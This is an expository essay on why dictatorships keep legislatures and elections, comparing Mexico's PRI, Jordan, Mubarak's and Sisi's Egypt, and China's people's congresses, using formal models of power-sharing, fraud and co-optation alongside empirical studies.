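Suppose the government collects 100 in 70 percent of years and 50 in the rest, and the ruler has promised his allies 40 percent of revenue. They should receive 40 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. If only the ruler sees the accounts, he can claim in a good year that revenue was 50, hand over 20 and keep 80 instead of 60. Allies who receive 20 cannot tell whether the year was bad or the ruler lied.

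The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling. Let *p* be the chance that they rebel and succeed after receiving only 20. If a ruler who falls loses that year's income, and we ignore later years, a ruler who cheats expects to keep 80 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* reaches 0.25, this is no better than the 60 he keeps by being honest. So if half of rebellions succeed, the allies must rebel at least half the time they receive only 20 to make cheating unprofitable.

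But an honest ruler also pays 20 in every bad year. He therefore has a 7.5 percent chance of losing power each year (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), and a roughly even chance of falling within nine years, although he has never cheated anyone. The allies suffer too, because half their rebellions fail and the ruler punishes those who took part.

A council or legislature in which the allies can inspect the accounts removes this risk. They no longer need to rebel in bad years, and in good years the threat of rebellion is enough to keep the ruler honest. The ruler therefore has a selfish reason to let them see the accounts. However, the council only works if the allies' threat to rebel is strong enough. If rebellions succeed less than 25 percent of the time, the ruler gains by cheating even when the allies rebel every time they catch him, so no promise is credible and the council is useless.

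In the full model the ruler also cares about future income, which he loses if he falls, and in a crisis there is nothing at all to share. Let *s* be the allies' share, *g* the chance of a good year and *p* now simply the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The ruler keeps his promise without institutions if he values next year's income, as a fraction of this year's, at no less than

*s* / (*s* + *p*(*g* − *s*)).

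With institutions the requirement falls to

*s* / (*s* + *pg*(1 − *s*)).

If the share is 0.4, the chance of a good year is 0.7, and half of rebellions succeed, a ruler needs patience of at least 0.73 to share power without a council and 0.66 with one. Institutions therefore preserve the bargain only for rulers whose patience lies between those two values. If only one rebellion in ten succeeds, the thresholds rise to 0.93 and 0.90, so hardly any ruler is patient enough to share power, with or without a council.

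Boix and Svolik also model when an ally rebels. Each ally has only a rough idea of what a challenger would pay and does not know what the others have heard. Suppose a rebellion needs a fraction *k* of the allies to succeed, the ruler pays each of them *b*, and those who join a failed rebellion lose *r*. An undecided ally considers every level of participation equally likely, so he puts the chance of failure at *k*. Staying loyal is worth *kb* to him, and joining is worth the challenger's offer minus *kr*. He joins if the offer exceeds *k*(*b* + *r*). A ruler can protect himself by paying more or punishing harder. A weak ruler, who needs many allies, is in more danger because a smaller fraction of them can bring him down.

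Magaloni thinks politicians learned from Obregón's murder when to act together. Boix and Svolik doubt that a shared understanding has much influence on rebellion, where people risk their lives, and give more weight to pay, punishment and the balance of power.

Their best example of a council whose members could not threaten the ruler is the Soviet Politburo. Its formal rules hardly changed under Stalin, but after the purges of 1936 to 1938 his colleagues could no longer remove him. He decided who attended, where and when they met, and what they discussed. They often met late at night, with no record. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the others met without him about 40 times a year, with regular agendas and committees. With power more equal among those present, they went back to following rules.

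The model fits Mexico less closely. Boix and Svolik point out that coups ended, and the economy began to grow steadily, after the new party gave the elite a place to share information and state its demands. But the revolts of the 1920s were about the presidency, and there is little sign that the generals had mistaken a bad year for theft. The army's defeat in 1929 may also have helped end the revolts. Magaloni's account of careers and fixed terms explains more of what the generals were fighting over, while the council model better explains why power-sharing needs both information and force.

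### Majorities larger than victory required

A party career was attractive only as long as the party kept winning. In the same chapter, Magaloni describes the choice facing a politician who is thinking of leaving the PRI. The value of staying is his chance of getting the PRI's nomination, times his chance of winning with it, times the value of the office, minus the cost of the campaign. As a hypothetical example, if he has a 30 percent chance of the nomination and PRI candidates win 95 percent of the time, staying is worth about 29 percent of the value of the office, ignoring campaign costs. If he could certainly run for an opposition party but would have only a 5 percent chance of winning, leaving is worth 5 percent. If the PRI's chance of winning then falls to 60 percent and the opposition's rises to 40 percent, staying is worth 18 percent and leaving is worth 40 percent.

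The PRI therefore had reason to want more than a bare majority. Magaloni argues that it sought huge margins and high turnout, and painted streets and towns in its colours, to create an image of invincibility. The image was mainly meant to convince the party's own politicians that they had no future outside it.

The PRI could win such majorities without being liked. In *Tragic Brilliance*, Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast (2008) argue that a system of rewards and punishments led citizens to actively support the party even when they disapproved of the regime. Election results showed the PRI which districts were loyal, so it could give those districts irrigation, housing or subsidies and withhold them from the rest. Voters who disliked the PRI but expected it to win therefore had good reason to vote for it, and each large victory made the next one easier.

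Fraud widened the PRI's margins, but for decades it rarely decided an election. It was most common in the countryside, where the opposition could not watch the count and in most places did not run a candidate, so the PRI was inflating its vote where it had already won.

Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), finds that parties in many countries cheat in elections they cannot lose, often openly. In a summary of his theory that The Dish quoted in *Rigging The Vote* (2010), he objects to the usual view that parties cheat to win close races, because many manipulated elections end in overwhelming victories. He argues that manipulation also changes what people expect and whether they take part in politics. Citizens, bureaucrats, unions and business people who see that a party can cheat on a large scale will hesitate to oppose it later.

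Leventoğlu and colleagues object that a ruler can only signal something he knows and others do not. A ruler is as uncertain of his popularity as anyone, because knowledge of it is scattered among the citizens. Fraud does not prove popularity either, because a popular ruler can win without it, and an unpopular ruler who needs it would reveal his weakness by cheating. They add that governments usually try to hide fraud, which makes little sense if its purpose is to impress people.

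Fraud can, however, show a ruler's coercive strength, meaning his control over officials, police and soldiers. He knows more about this strength than his rivals do, and large-scale fraud can reveal it even to people who do not believe the election result. This works only if weak rulers find it harder to get away with fraud. They do in the model of Leventoğlu and colleagues, because fraud can set off unrest, and a ruler who is both weak and unpopular cannot risk it.

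Even so, they conclude that fraud mainly conceals what kind of ruler the public has, because a strong but unpopular ruler who cheats looks just like a popular one who won honestly. In their model, an election signals strength only if people think the ruler is weak but popular when he is in fact strong. Simpser's argument therefore works best for blatant fraud, where nobody doubts that the ruler cheated.

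The objection is weaker against Magaloni's argument about majorities, which doesn't assume that the PRI knew its popularity in advance. If an honest count gives the party 80 percent, ambitious politicians learn that they would probably lose outside it, even if the result surprises the president too. She also doubts that ballot stuffing alone could have persuaded powerful members of the party, some of whom presumably knew about it. The timing is further evidence against treating fraud in Mexico as a display of strength. The PRI cheated more after the debt crisis of 1982, when it was weakening, than in the decades when it seemed unbeatable.

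### The count of 1988 and the defeat of 2000

By the late 1980s the bargain inside the party was failing. The debt crisis had begun a long period of economic stagnation, and officials with technical training but little experience of elections had taken over the top government posts. Traditional politicians resented both their market reforms and their control of the party. In 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of the former president, led a group of prominent members out of the PRI. He ran for president in 1988 with the support of several small left-wing parties.

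On election night, 6 July, the first returns showed a very narrow gap between Cárdenas and the PRI's Carlos Salinas. The authorities stopped publishing results after counting about 2 percent of the tally sheets and blamed a technical failure. President Miguel de la Madrid wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered the interruption. The official result gave Salinas 50.7 percent and Cárdenas 32.5 percent.

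Much of the cheating seems to have happened several days after the vote, when 300 district councils added up the results from the polling stations. The PRI had a majority on every council and could outvote any objection. In one district in Puebla, an opposition representative complained that the secretary was adding a zero to Salinas's totals, so that 73 votes became 730. About a third of the surviving tally sheets show blatant alterations, and the altered sheets most often come from polling stations where the opposition had no representative.

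Nobody can now say who won, because the government destroyed the ballots in 1992. Magaloni has no doubt that the PRI committed fraud, but thinks it impossible to establish whether the party needed fraud to keep the presidency or only to lift Salinas above 50 percent. That threshold mattered because newly elected members of Congress had to ratify the presidential election, and with a smaller share of the vote the PRI could not have done so alone. If Salinas really did win, the extra votes were useful for ratifying his victory, which has little to do with looking invincible.

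They did not make the PRI look invincible either. Protests against the result faded, partly because the opposition was divided, and Salinas took office. Earlier splits had left no lasting rival, but the movement behind Cárdenas became the Party of the Democratic Revolution. Politicians who fell out with the PRI now had another party to join, and the opposition had shown that it could seriously contest the presidency.

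In 2000 the PRI lost to Vicente Fox of the National Action Party, a long-established opposition party, and President Ernesto Zedillo conceded. Magaloni argues from this that fraud alone cannot explain the PRI's long rule, since it had cheated in 1988 but now gave up the presidency peacefully. Mexico had also transformed its electoral institutions during the 1990s.

Leventoğlu and colleagues suggest that the PRI of 1988 was unpopular but still strong enough to survive the anger that fraud might cause, while the PRI of 2000 was both unpopular and weak. Zedillo learned from the election how unpopular he was and chose to leave. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because they infer the party's weakness largely from its giving up power. They are also inconsistent about how people generally saw the PRI, as strong but possibly unpopular in one passage and as strong and popular just before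 its defeat in another.

Conceding the presidency did the party less harm than a revolution might have. The PRI won the office back after two six-year terms in opposition. *Democratization and authoritarian party survival*, a study of the PRI between 1980 and 2012, examines how the party held together without the resources of the presidency.

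## Jordan and Egypt: parliamentary seats as rewards

Mexico's ruling party rewarded loyal politicians with careers. King Hussein of Jordan had no ruling party, and Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president from 1981 to 2011, had one that could not control its own candidates. Both men still held elections, and candidates competed hard for seats in parliament. Scholars disagree about whether rulers keep such parliaments to bargain with opponents over policy or to distribute jobs, favours and legal protection.

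### A place to bargain

Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) model a dictator who may need other people's cooperation to produce wealth and may also face a threat of rebellion. The dictator can offer policy concessions and a share of the spoils. Dictators who need more cooperation concede more on policy but share fewer spoils, while those who face a greater threat of rebellion offer more of both.

A ruler who needs people more can have reason to pay them less. If the ruler's income comes from factories, paying off owners and workers uses up the money the factories bring in, while a better labour law or tariff may make them willing to produce more. Rebels, by contrast, compare the ruler's whole offer with what they could take by force.

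Rulers can hand out spoils in private, but Gandhi and Przeworski assume that policy concessions need legislatures and parties, where the ruler and the opposition can bargain. They could therefore test the theory on all dictatorships between 1946 and 1996 by counting institutions, which is easier than counting concessions. In her later book, which extends the data to 2002, Gandhi found that legislatures had more parties where rulers needed more cooperation or faced a stronger opposition.

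Gandhi has more direct evidence of policy concessions than party counts provide, since they do not show whether any party obtained one. Dictatorships with legislatures and parties allowed more freedom of speech, gave workers more freedom to organise, and spent less on the military. The effect on social spending was mixed.

### Jordan's bargain of 1989

Jordan's parliament had not functioned normally for more than two decades when Hussein held an election in 1989. According to Kao (2015), in *Electoral Institutions, Ethnicity, and Clientelism*, Jordan had cut subsidies on bread, fuel and other goods in return for aid from the International Monetary Fund. Prices rose and unrest spread. The election was partly a way to relieve the pressure, although preparations had begun four years earlier.

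Parties were still illegal, but members of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, could stand as individuals. They made up about 4 percent of the candidates and won 28 percent of the seats. Together with 12 independent Islamists, they had influence over 34 of the 80 seats. This bloc gathered enough votes in the lower house to pass a ban on alcohol. It also supported the prime minister in a vote of confidence after he promised to pursue a 14-point Islamist agenda. The Brotherhood later won many of these points in negotiations over a National Charter, which also stated that only the Hashemite royal family could rule Jordan. The king thus made concessions on policy while keeping power, much as the theory of co-optation would predict.

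Before the next election, in 1993, the government changed the voting rules. In 1989 each voter could cast as many votes as their district had seats, between two and nine. Under the new rules each voter had only one vote, although most districts still elected several deputies. Political scientists call this system the *single non-transferable vote*.

To explain why it hurts parties, Kao imagines one with 4,050 supporters in a district where about 1,000 votes win a seat. Under the old rules, supporters could vote for all the party's candidates, and each would get 4,050 votes. Under the new rules, the party can win four seats only if its supporters divide almost equally among four candidates. If 1,800 vote for the most popular candidate, the other three average 750 votes each and may all lose. Nominating only three candidates is safer, but the party then gives up a seat it might have won. A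 tribe that unites behind one candidate avoids this problem.

The Islamists' total fell from 34 seats in 1989 to 22 in 1993. They boycotted the 1997 election, and won 16 of 110 seats in 2003 and 6 in 2007. In Ellen Lust-Okar's explanation of the initial fall, people with several votes could support both candidates who shared their beliefs and candidates who would get them benefits, but people with one vote chose the benefits. Kao thinks this is incomplete, because the Brotherhood also offered benefits through its charity's hospitals, clinics and schools. In her view, the new rules would have hurt any broad party, whatever it offered.

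### Deputies as go-betweens

Lust-Okar calls such elections *competitive clientelism*. Candidates compete to become go-betweens who obtain jobs, permits and services from the state for their voters. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Jordan's electoral laws since 1993 have been designed to fill parliament with "services representatives" of this kind.

There is plenty of demand for them. In a 2014 survey reported in The Jordan Times' *Jordanians see wasta as essential to obtain gov’t jobs*, between 60 and 90 percent of respondents said that *wasta*, the use of personal and family connections, was essential for getting a government job. As Lust, in *Jordan Votes*, describes a later election, people still chose candidates from their own networks and did not expect them to solve the country's problems. (She is the same scholar, now publishing under a shorter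 name.)

Kao and her assistants studied more than a thousand letters that deputies had written to government offices on behalf of constituents. For six deputies, she then compared the letters with lists of the tribes in their districts. Deputies from districts with several seats had won with their own tribe's votes and favoured its members afterwards. Those from single-member districts had needed votes from several tribes and spread their help more evenly. Six deputies are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it suggests that electoral rules affect who gets help from the state long after the election.

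Elections also help the king supervise these go-betweens. An appointed official might keep the benefits for himself, and the palace would have trouble finding out. Voters know whether their deputy has helped them, and they can replace him if he has not. Gandhi and Lust-Okar report that fewer than 20 percent of Jordanian deputies returned to parliament in the 1990s. But Kao found that the same tribes kept winning seats, often by taking turns, so competition was less open than that figure suggests.

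A deputy can help his voters only if ministries grant his requests, so he risks losing that help if he criticises the government. Kao argues that deputies therefore lose interest in drafting laws or checking what ministries do. Parliament had given opponents some influence over the king in 1989, but the later system made deputies dependent on him.

This change helps settle a dispute about Jordan. Blaydes (2011), in *Elections and Distributive Politics in Mubarak's Egypt*, objects that Gandhi and Przeworski treated the presence of Islamists in Jordan's parliament as evidence of policy compromises, although specialists on the country say that deputies see their job as delivering services. Her objection fits the later parliaments well but the one elected in 1989 badly, because its Islamist members traded their votes for promises on policy. Those promises were not secure, since Hussein, as Gandhi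 notes, closed and reopened parliament four times.

Jordan also rewarded different people from those the theory of co-optation predicts. The government drew district boundaries and allocated seats to favour rural tribes, already its most loyal supporters, over Jordanians of West Bank origin. This kept supporters loyal but gave many other citizens little reason to take part. Turnout in the 2024 election was 32 percent (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

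### Egypt's auction for seats

Under Mubarak, Egypt's parliament had broad powers on paper, but the president controlled a docile majority. In a single meeting in 1997, deputies approved 87 international agreements, 18 of them without any discussion. Candidates still spent heavily to win seats. Blaydes cites an Egyptian newspaper's figure of more than 12 million Egyptian pounds (about 2 million dollars at the time) for the average campaign in 2005, when the legal limit was 70,000 pounds. The figure is probably rough, since candidates had good reason to hide illegal spending, but it gives an idea of what a seat was worth to them.

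A seat was valuable partly because it gave access to ministers and officials, who could speed up a licence or help with a public contract, and partly because it gave immunity. The authorities could not arrest a deputy or charge him with a crime unless two-thirds of parliament voted to lift his immunity, and other deputies with questionable business dealings were reluctant to set a precedent. Blaydes argues that immunity made a seat a more credible reward than simple permission to be corrupt. It can't have fully protected deputies from the president, who controlled the majority, so it was probably more useful against prosecutors and business rivals.

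She compares the elections to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. Suppose two equally strong candidates compete for a seat worth 10 million pounds to each of them, and each is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing to 10 million. A candidate who spends 6 million then has a 60 percent chance of winning, which is worth 6 million to him, the same as he spent. This is true of any amount up to 10 million, so neither candidate can gain by changing his plan. On average each spends 5 million, so together they spend 10 million, the full value of the seat.

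Most of this money went to voters, as cash, gifts and favours. The ruling National Democratic Party (NDP) did not finance its candidates' campaigns, so Mubarak got wealthy Egyptians to pay for mobilising voters and for some redistribution to the poor. The seats he offered in return cost the treasury little directly, because their value was largely the opportunity to make money elsewhere, and the public bore the cost through corruption.

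The auction comparison has a problem that Blaydes does not discuss in her introduction. If candidates together spend everything the seats are worth, the business elite as a whole gains nothing, so it is unclear why the seats should make it loyal. Real contests are less even than the example, and a man with a large clan or a well-known name may win by spending much less than the seat is worth to him. Trager, writing for the Washington Institute, says Egypt's small districts favoured businessmen close to the security services in the cities, and clans and tribes in the countryside.

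Blaydes also argues that deputies who used their immunity to break the law could be prosecuted if they lost it, whether under Mubarak or a later government. The regime collected information about their dealings. These deputies therefore had reason to keep supporting Mubarak even if their seats proved a poor investment.

Unlike Mexico's PRI, Egypt's NDP did not try to look invincible. Turnout was typically below a quarter of eligible voters. In 2005, 85 percent of candidates ran as independents, many of them NDP members whom the party had not nominated. The members who won rejoined the party, which sometimes needed them for its majority. Running against the official candidate risked splitting the PRI, but in Egypt it was an ordinary way to enter parliament, and it showed the leadership who could win votes.

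Blaydes estimates that illiterate Egyptians voted at nearly twice the rate of literate ones, presumably because a small payment mattered more to them. She had to infer this from local totals, a method that can mislead if, for example, literate people in poor districts behave differently from literate people elsewhere. She also found from census data that water and sewerage improved less between 1986 and 1996 in areas that supported the opposition than in areas that supported the regime's candidates.

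Egypt's 2005 election was the most violent of Mubarak's presidency. Mohamed (2024) argues that the regime relied on violence where it had little chance of winning over local elites and voters with rewards, and where violence would do it little political harm.

### Why not simply hand out the benefits?

A ruler could reward rich supporters with contracts, licences or even immunity by decree, without a parliament. This objection hardly weakens Gandhi and Przeworski's argument, because they accept that spoils can be distributed this way and claim only that bargaining over policy needs a parliament. It is more serious for Lust-Okar and Blaydes, because there is hardly any bargaining over policy in the parliaments they describe.

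One reason to hold elections rather than appoint deputies is that appointments make enemies. When there are too few rewards for everyone who feels entitled to one, those passed over can blame the ruler. Gandhi and Lust-Okar suggest that elites may see an election as fairer, since the result depends on each candidate's own efforts to persuade or buy voters. Lust, in *Democratization by Elections?*, adds that losers can hope to do better next time. This hope was realistic in Egypt, where only 19 to 40 percent of deputies kept their seats in the multiparty elections since the mid-1980s.

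Blaydes points out that a lottery or a queue could also distribute seats without the president choosing, but neither would make candidates spend money on voters or reveal who was popular. She also thinks elections make promises of future rewards more believable, because cancelling them would cost the ruler support at home and abroad. This second argument is weaker for Jordan, where the king had gone without a working parliament for two decades.

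These replies explain why competition is useful to a ruler, but they don't fully explain why the prize should be a seat in a national parliament, since competitive elections to local councils could serve some of the same purposes. The reason is probably partly historical. Blaydes thinks Egypt's rulers discovered by trial and error that elections helped them manage the elite, rather than introducing elections for that purpose. In *Elections and Elite Management* (2011), a chapter of the same book, she also accepts that elections help a ruler look legitimate to foreign governments that provide aid, though she considers this only part of the explanation. She expects rulers with large oil revenues to need elections less, since they can satisfy more people directly.

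### The election of 2010 and its successors

In 2005 Muslim Brotherhood candidates, running as independents, won 88 seats, about a fifth of parliament. They won none in the first round of the November 2010 election. The Brotherhood and the liberal Wafd party then withdrew from the run-off, and the NDP took more than four-fifths of the seats. Mass protests began on 25 January 2011, seven weeks after the run-off, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

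The uprising came soon after the election, but a fairer vote might not have saved Mubarak. Shutting the opposition out of parliament did remove one of the few reasons its leaders had for restraint, and the result gave Egyptians another grievance. But protesters in Tunisia had just driven out Ben Ali, which showed Egyptians that an Arab president could fall, and Egyptians had been angry about police brutality and corruption long before the vote.

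Still, the episode fits poorly with Gandhi and Przeworski's theory, which predicts larger concessions when the threat of rebellion grows. Mubarak offered fewer shortly before a revolt. He may have misjudged the danger, which is easy to do when people hide their views, but Blaydes notes that jokes, articles and blogs against Mubarak circulated quite openly.

Her account had described the system as stable for the time being, but warned that corruption might undermine it in the long run. She expected workers, peasants and students, perhaps allied with Islamists, to lead any mass movement for democracy. She had also called the army the regime's final guarantor. In February 2011 the generals let Mubarak go and took power themselves. Parliamentary seats had helped keep the businessmen who bought them loyal, but had not done the same for the army, and the businessmen could not stop it.

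Egypt had no parliament between the summer of 2013, when the army removed an elected Islamist president, and the autumn of 2015. Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the takeover and then became president, left less to competition than Mubarak had. According to the Middle East Democracy Center's *All the President's MPs*, the security agencies assembled a coalition of candidates for the 2015 election and arranged for wealthy businessmen to finance campaigns. Most of the winners joined a bloc that held 317 of the 596 seats.

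The election of late 2025 went further in this direction. Voters chose 568 deputies, half from party lists and half in individual districts, and Sisi could appoint another 28, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Egyptian Democracy Is What Sisi Makes of It* (2025). Hamdy's *No Place for Opposition* (2025) reports that before the vote, the authorities excluded several opposition candidates under rules on military exemption and drug tests. The National Election Authority said it applied the law equally to everyone.

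The number of candidates for individual seats fell by nearly 35 percent compared with 2020. A commentary in Al Manassa (2025), an Egyptian news outlet, attributes this to a general belief that the results were already decided. The exclusions may also have put people off. Either way, the auction account predicts this, because few people will pay for a campaign if officials have already picked the winner. The same commentary says parliamentary immunity still attracted businessmen with no background in politics, and the approved lists included siblings and spouses of senior officials. Under this system, a businessman who wants immunity has more reason to court the people who draw up the lists than to spend money on voters.

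## China's people's congresses: representation within limits

The Chinese Communist Party has long had the kind of control over candidates that Egypt's government has moved towards since 2015. It allows no opposition party, and its officials decide who may stand for election. Yet it maintains a huge system of legislatures, and researchers have found evidence that these reward business people, provide information about local grievances and give ministries a place to bargain.

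### Who elects the deputies

China has people's congresses at five levels: township, county, municipal, provincial and national. Voters directly elect the township and county congresses every five years. County congresses elect the deputies to municipal congresses, which elect the deputies to provincial congresses, which in turn elect the deputies to the National People's Congress (NPC). In the current round of direct elections, more than a billion voters are choosing over 2.6 million deputies, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026).

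Indirect election protects the national congress from upsets in local elections. Suppose voters in a tenth of the counties in every municipality elected congresses hostile to the party, and the majority in each congress chose all the deputies it sent to the next level. Hostile deputies would then make up about a tenth of each municipal congress. The other nine-tenths would outvote them when choosing provincial deputies, so no hostile deputies would reach the provincial or national congress.

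The congresses disappeared in 1966, at the start of Mao's Cultural Revolution, and the party restored them in the late 1970s. A 1979 law required secret ballots and more candidates than seats, and let voters nominate candidates. But party-led local election committees decide which nominees appear on the ballot, as Manion explains in *Information for Autocrats* (2015).

Beijing followed this procedure in its elections of 6 November 2026. Any ten voters could nominate a candidate, as could parties and official organisations. They proposed 8,381 people for 4,898 seats in the city's county-level district congresses. According to Beijing Daily (2026), the election committees relied on the party's personnel departments to vet these people. After group discussions among voters, the committees put 7,337 names on the ballot, about three for every two seats.

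Beijing Daily reported that groups of voters had nominated 85 percent of these candidates. That is weak evidence of their independence, because a party branch or an employer can easily find ten people to sign a nomination. Party members, who are a small minority of the population, won 65.7 percent of the seats.

Nearly 9.4 million people voted, according to Beijing Daily. That is about 98 percent of those who had registered by late October. Turnout was close to Soviet levels and, as in the Soviet Union, officials made voting easy. They took ballot boxes to people who could not travel and set up a polling station in the offices of the internet company Tencent, where voters chose two deputies from three candidates (Beijing News 2026). Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, voted in person, while his predecessor Hu Jintao had a member of staff vote for him, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026).

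### A congress that never votes no

The National People's Congress (NPC) has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets once a year, for eight days in 2026. For the rest of the year, a Standing Committee of about 170 members acts in its place and passes most laws. The constitution gives the NPC power to amend the constitution, fill the top state posts and approve the budget. But it has never voted down anything on its agenda, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a specialist website edited by Changhao Wei.

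The party's Politburo approves the nominees for state posts before the NPC meets, and there is nearly always one nominee for each post. NPC Observer's *How China Selects Its State Leaders for the Next Five Years* (2023) reports that deputies can mark their ballots in their seats or in secret booths at the back of the hall, but rarely use the booths because standing up attracts attention. In 2013 officials told deputies to leave the ballot unmarked if they approved of a nominee, so going to a booth came close to announcing dissent publicly, as it did in Soviet polling stations.

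The only contested posts are the ordinary seats on the Standing Committee. In 2018 there were 172 candidates for 159 seats. The 13 losers included military anti-corruption chiefs and officials whose careers had been damaged by major industrial accidents or political scandals. Deputies could reject people they disliked without threatening anyone at the top, and the leadership could see who was unpopular.

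In March 2018 the NPC abolished the two-term limit for China's president. The South China Morning Post's *China ends presidential term limits* gives the result as 2,958 votes in favour, 2 against, 3 abstentions and one invalid ballot. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that Xi cast the first ballot and that censors tried to suppress criticism online.

Magaloni argued that Mexico's ban on re-election worked because politicians could all see when a president broke it and expected each other to resist. China's limit on presidential terms was equally easy to observe, but it did not bind Xi. A deputy who disliked the change could not tell how many others did. The vote did not create Xi's power, because the presidency matters less than his posts at the head of the party and the armed forces, which had no such limit. But it suggests that the NPC gives China's elite little protection against a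 ruler who wants to stay.

The March 2026 votes listed by Changhao Wei (2026) were similarly one-sided. Deputies approved the government's annual report by 2,759 to 1, with 2 abstentions, and the new Five-Year Plan by 2,758 to 1. The Supreme People's Court's report drew the most opposition, with 44 votes against and 15 abstentions, but still received 98 percent support. The leadership can learn almost nothing from such results, except that deputies apparently feel slightly freer to criticise judges than the government.

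### What a seat is worth to a company

More than 500 deputies in the NPC of 2008 to 2012 were chief executives of companies. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, examined whether their companies profited from the seats. A simple comparison with other companies would mislead, since chief executives of successful companies are more likely to be chosen as deputies.

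Truex therefore weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they matched the represented companies' finances before 2008. Suppose the represented companies average 10 billion yuan in revenue, while the others have either 4 billion or 12 billion. If the larger ones get three-quarters of the weight, the comparison group also averages 10 billion. Truex matched several financial characteristics at once in this way, then compared how the two groups did after the deputies took their seats.

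He found that a seat was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points in returns and 3 to 4 points in operating profit margin in a given year. A seat would thus have raised a 10 percent margin to 13 or 14 percent. Most of the gain seems to have come from a better reputation, not from influence over policy. Investors and business partners presumably took the seat as a sign that the government approved of the company.

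This is good evidence that seats are valuable, as the reward explanation requires. It is weaker evidence that they win loyalty, because we cannot tell from profits how the chief executives would have behaved without a seat. Weighting also cannot correct for anything Truex did not measure. If the party gave seats to companies it already meant to favour, those companies would have earned some of the extra profit anyway.

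A businessman in Mubarak's Egypt had to spend heavily on voters to get this reward, while a Chinese chief executive has to please the officials who control nominations. The Chinese system ties the reward more closely to good behaviour, but poor voters get no money from it.

### Voters' nominees and party nominees

Rewards explain less about the local congresses, where most deputies are unpaid amateurs. Manion argues that these congresses mainly collect local knowledge. She used surveys of 5,130 local deputies and 983 of their constituents in Anhui, Hunan and Zhejiang provinces, along with 65 interviews.

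Manion found that voters and the party nominate different kinds of people. Voters prefer what she calls "good types", such as long-standing residents who know the district. The party nominates people who have the competence officials value and whom it presumes to be loyal. Township and county deputies do little lawmaking. They help constituents with practical problems and press local governments for roads and other projects, and the "good types" are especially likely to do so. In *Authoritarian Parochialism*, Manion compares this to pork-barrel politics in democracies, though it takes place outside the legislature.

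Election committees could use their veto to keep voters' favourites off the ballot, but Manion thinks they often hold back because an election can fail. It fails unless more than half the electorate votes and a candidate wins more than half of the votes cast. Suppose 900 of a district's 1,000 voters turn out to fill one seat. If 430 choose one candidate, 400 choose the other and 70 spoil their ballots or write in another name, nobody reaches the 451 votes needed. The committee must then organise another election, and its superiors will notice. Only 1 to 2 percent of township and county elections failed in 2001 and 2006, possibly because committees leave enough popular people on the ballot.

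Local governments have their own reason to listen to deputies. The party committee one level up decides officials' promotions and scores them against targets, and serious unrest cancels out their success on other targets. Manion cites an official count of about 87,000 protests, riots and similar incidents in 2005, ten times as many as in the early 1990s, and thinks the true number was probably higher. An official who hears of a grievance from a deputy may be able to deal with it before people protest.

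These findings support the information explanation, but most of the information goes to local officials rather than the ruler. Leaders in Beijing get cruder signs that a local party committee is ignoring people, such as a failed election or a congress packed with officials. The leaders can also learn about discontent from petitions and digital surveillance, neither of which requires an election.

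Every deputy in the survey had passed the party's vetting, so it has no data on the people the committees turned away. Ordinary people also don't seem to value the congresses much. A high proportion of villagers told Manion's team that they had not voted in the last congress election, and many could not name their deputies. In *Selectoral Connection*, Manion quotes a street vendor who called voting a waste of time because the results had "all been worked out ahead of time". Her later article, *"Good Types" in Authoritarian Elections* (Manion 2017), draws on a survey of 4,071 local deputies and finds that voters with a local problem also contacted regime insiders as a hedge.

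### Schools, but not political reform

Voters do not choose NPC deputies, so deputies have less reason to take up citizens' concerns. To test whether they do so anyway, Truex (2016) compared deputies' proposals with public opinion in *Testing Representation*, a chapter of his book on the NPC. He found that the two matched on everyday matters, but deputies kept silent about political reform. He calls this "representation within bounds".

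His leading example is Zhou Hongyu, a deputy who made 212 formal proposals between 2003 and 2012, often based on emails from citizens. In 2003 Zhou proposed free compulsory schooling in the countryside. The Ministry of Finance said the country could not afford it. Zhou worked out the cost with other experts, proposed it again in 2004 and reportedly slipped the premier a copy. Two years later a new law guaranteed rural children nine years of free schooling.

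Zhou gave the government a cost estimate along with his complaint, which an ordinary petition seldom does. But he was unusually energetic, and the government may have been moving towards free schooling anyway. The match with public opinion is also hard to interpret, because deputies and citizens follow the same news, and a deputy can raise a popular concern without having heard about it from anyone in the district. The silence on political reform is easier to explain, since deputies who depend on the party for renomination have an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Their silence also means that the leadership learns little from them about the discontent most likely to threaten it.

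### Ministries behind the deputies

Chinese laws are often delayed, even though the congress never votes no. Truex reports in an abstract published by NPC Observer (2018) that 48 percent of laws missed the period set in the legislative plan and about 12 percent took more than ten years. He attributes delay mainly to divisions within the ruling coalition. A bill stalls while agencies disagree, and can move again when the public suddenly starts paying attention, as happened with the Food Safety Law.

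Lü, Liu and Li (2018) studied proposals on education policy in the NPC and in the advisory conference that meets alongside it, and found that ministries also use deputies to compete with each other. According to Williamson and Magaloni's (2020) summary in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, powerful agencies use deputies as "proxies", who form a coalition, then draft and submit a proposal that suits the agency. The coalition shows the party's top leaders how strongly part of the elite feels about the issue. Recruiting deputies takes effort, so it is better evidence of support than a letter to the leaders, which any agency could send.

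Deputies' bills can make such disagreements public. In 2025 three bills called for a law on agricultural insurance. According to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026), the finance and agriculture ministries replied that the law was very necessary, while the financial regulator thought it was too early for one. When other deputies proposed cutting the top income tax rate of 45 percent, the finance ministry and the tax administration defended the rate. The replies do not show whether any agency had prompted the deputies.

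Conflict between agencies seems to limit how much a bill changes once it is before the legislature. Yang et al. compared 133 bills from 2008 to 2023 with the final laws, using a form of *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Bills changed more when the party leadership or the public took an interest, and less when responsibility was divided among many agencies. If agencies did most of their bargaining in the legislature, one might expect bills involving many agencies to change more. Agencies may settle their differences before a bill arrives, or block each other's amendments. Edit distance is a rough measure, since replacing "may" with "must" changes one word but can matter more than adding a paragraph.

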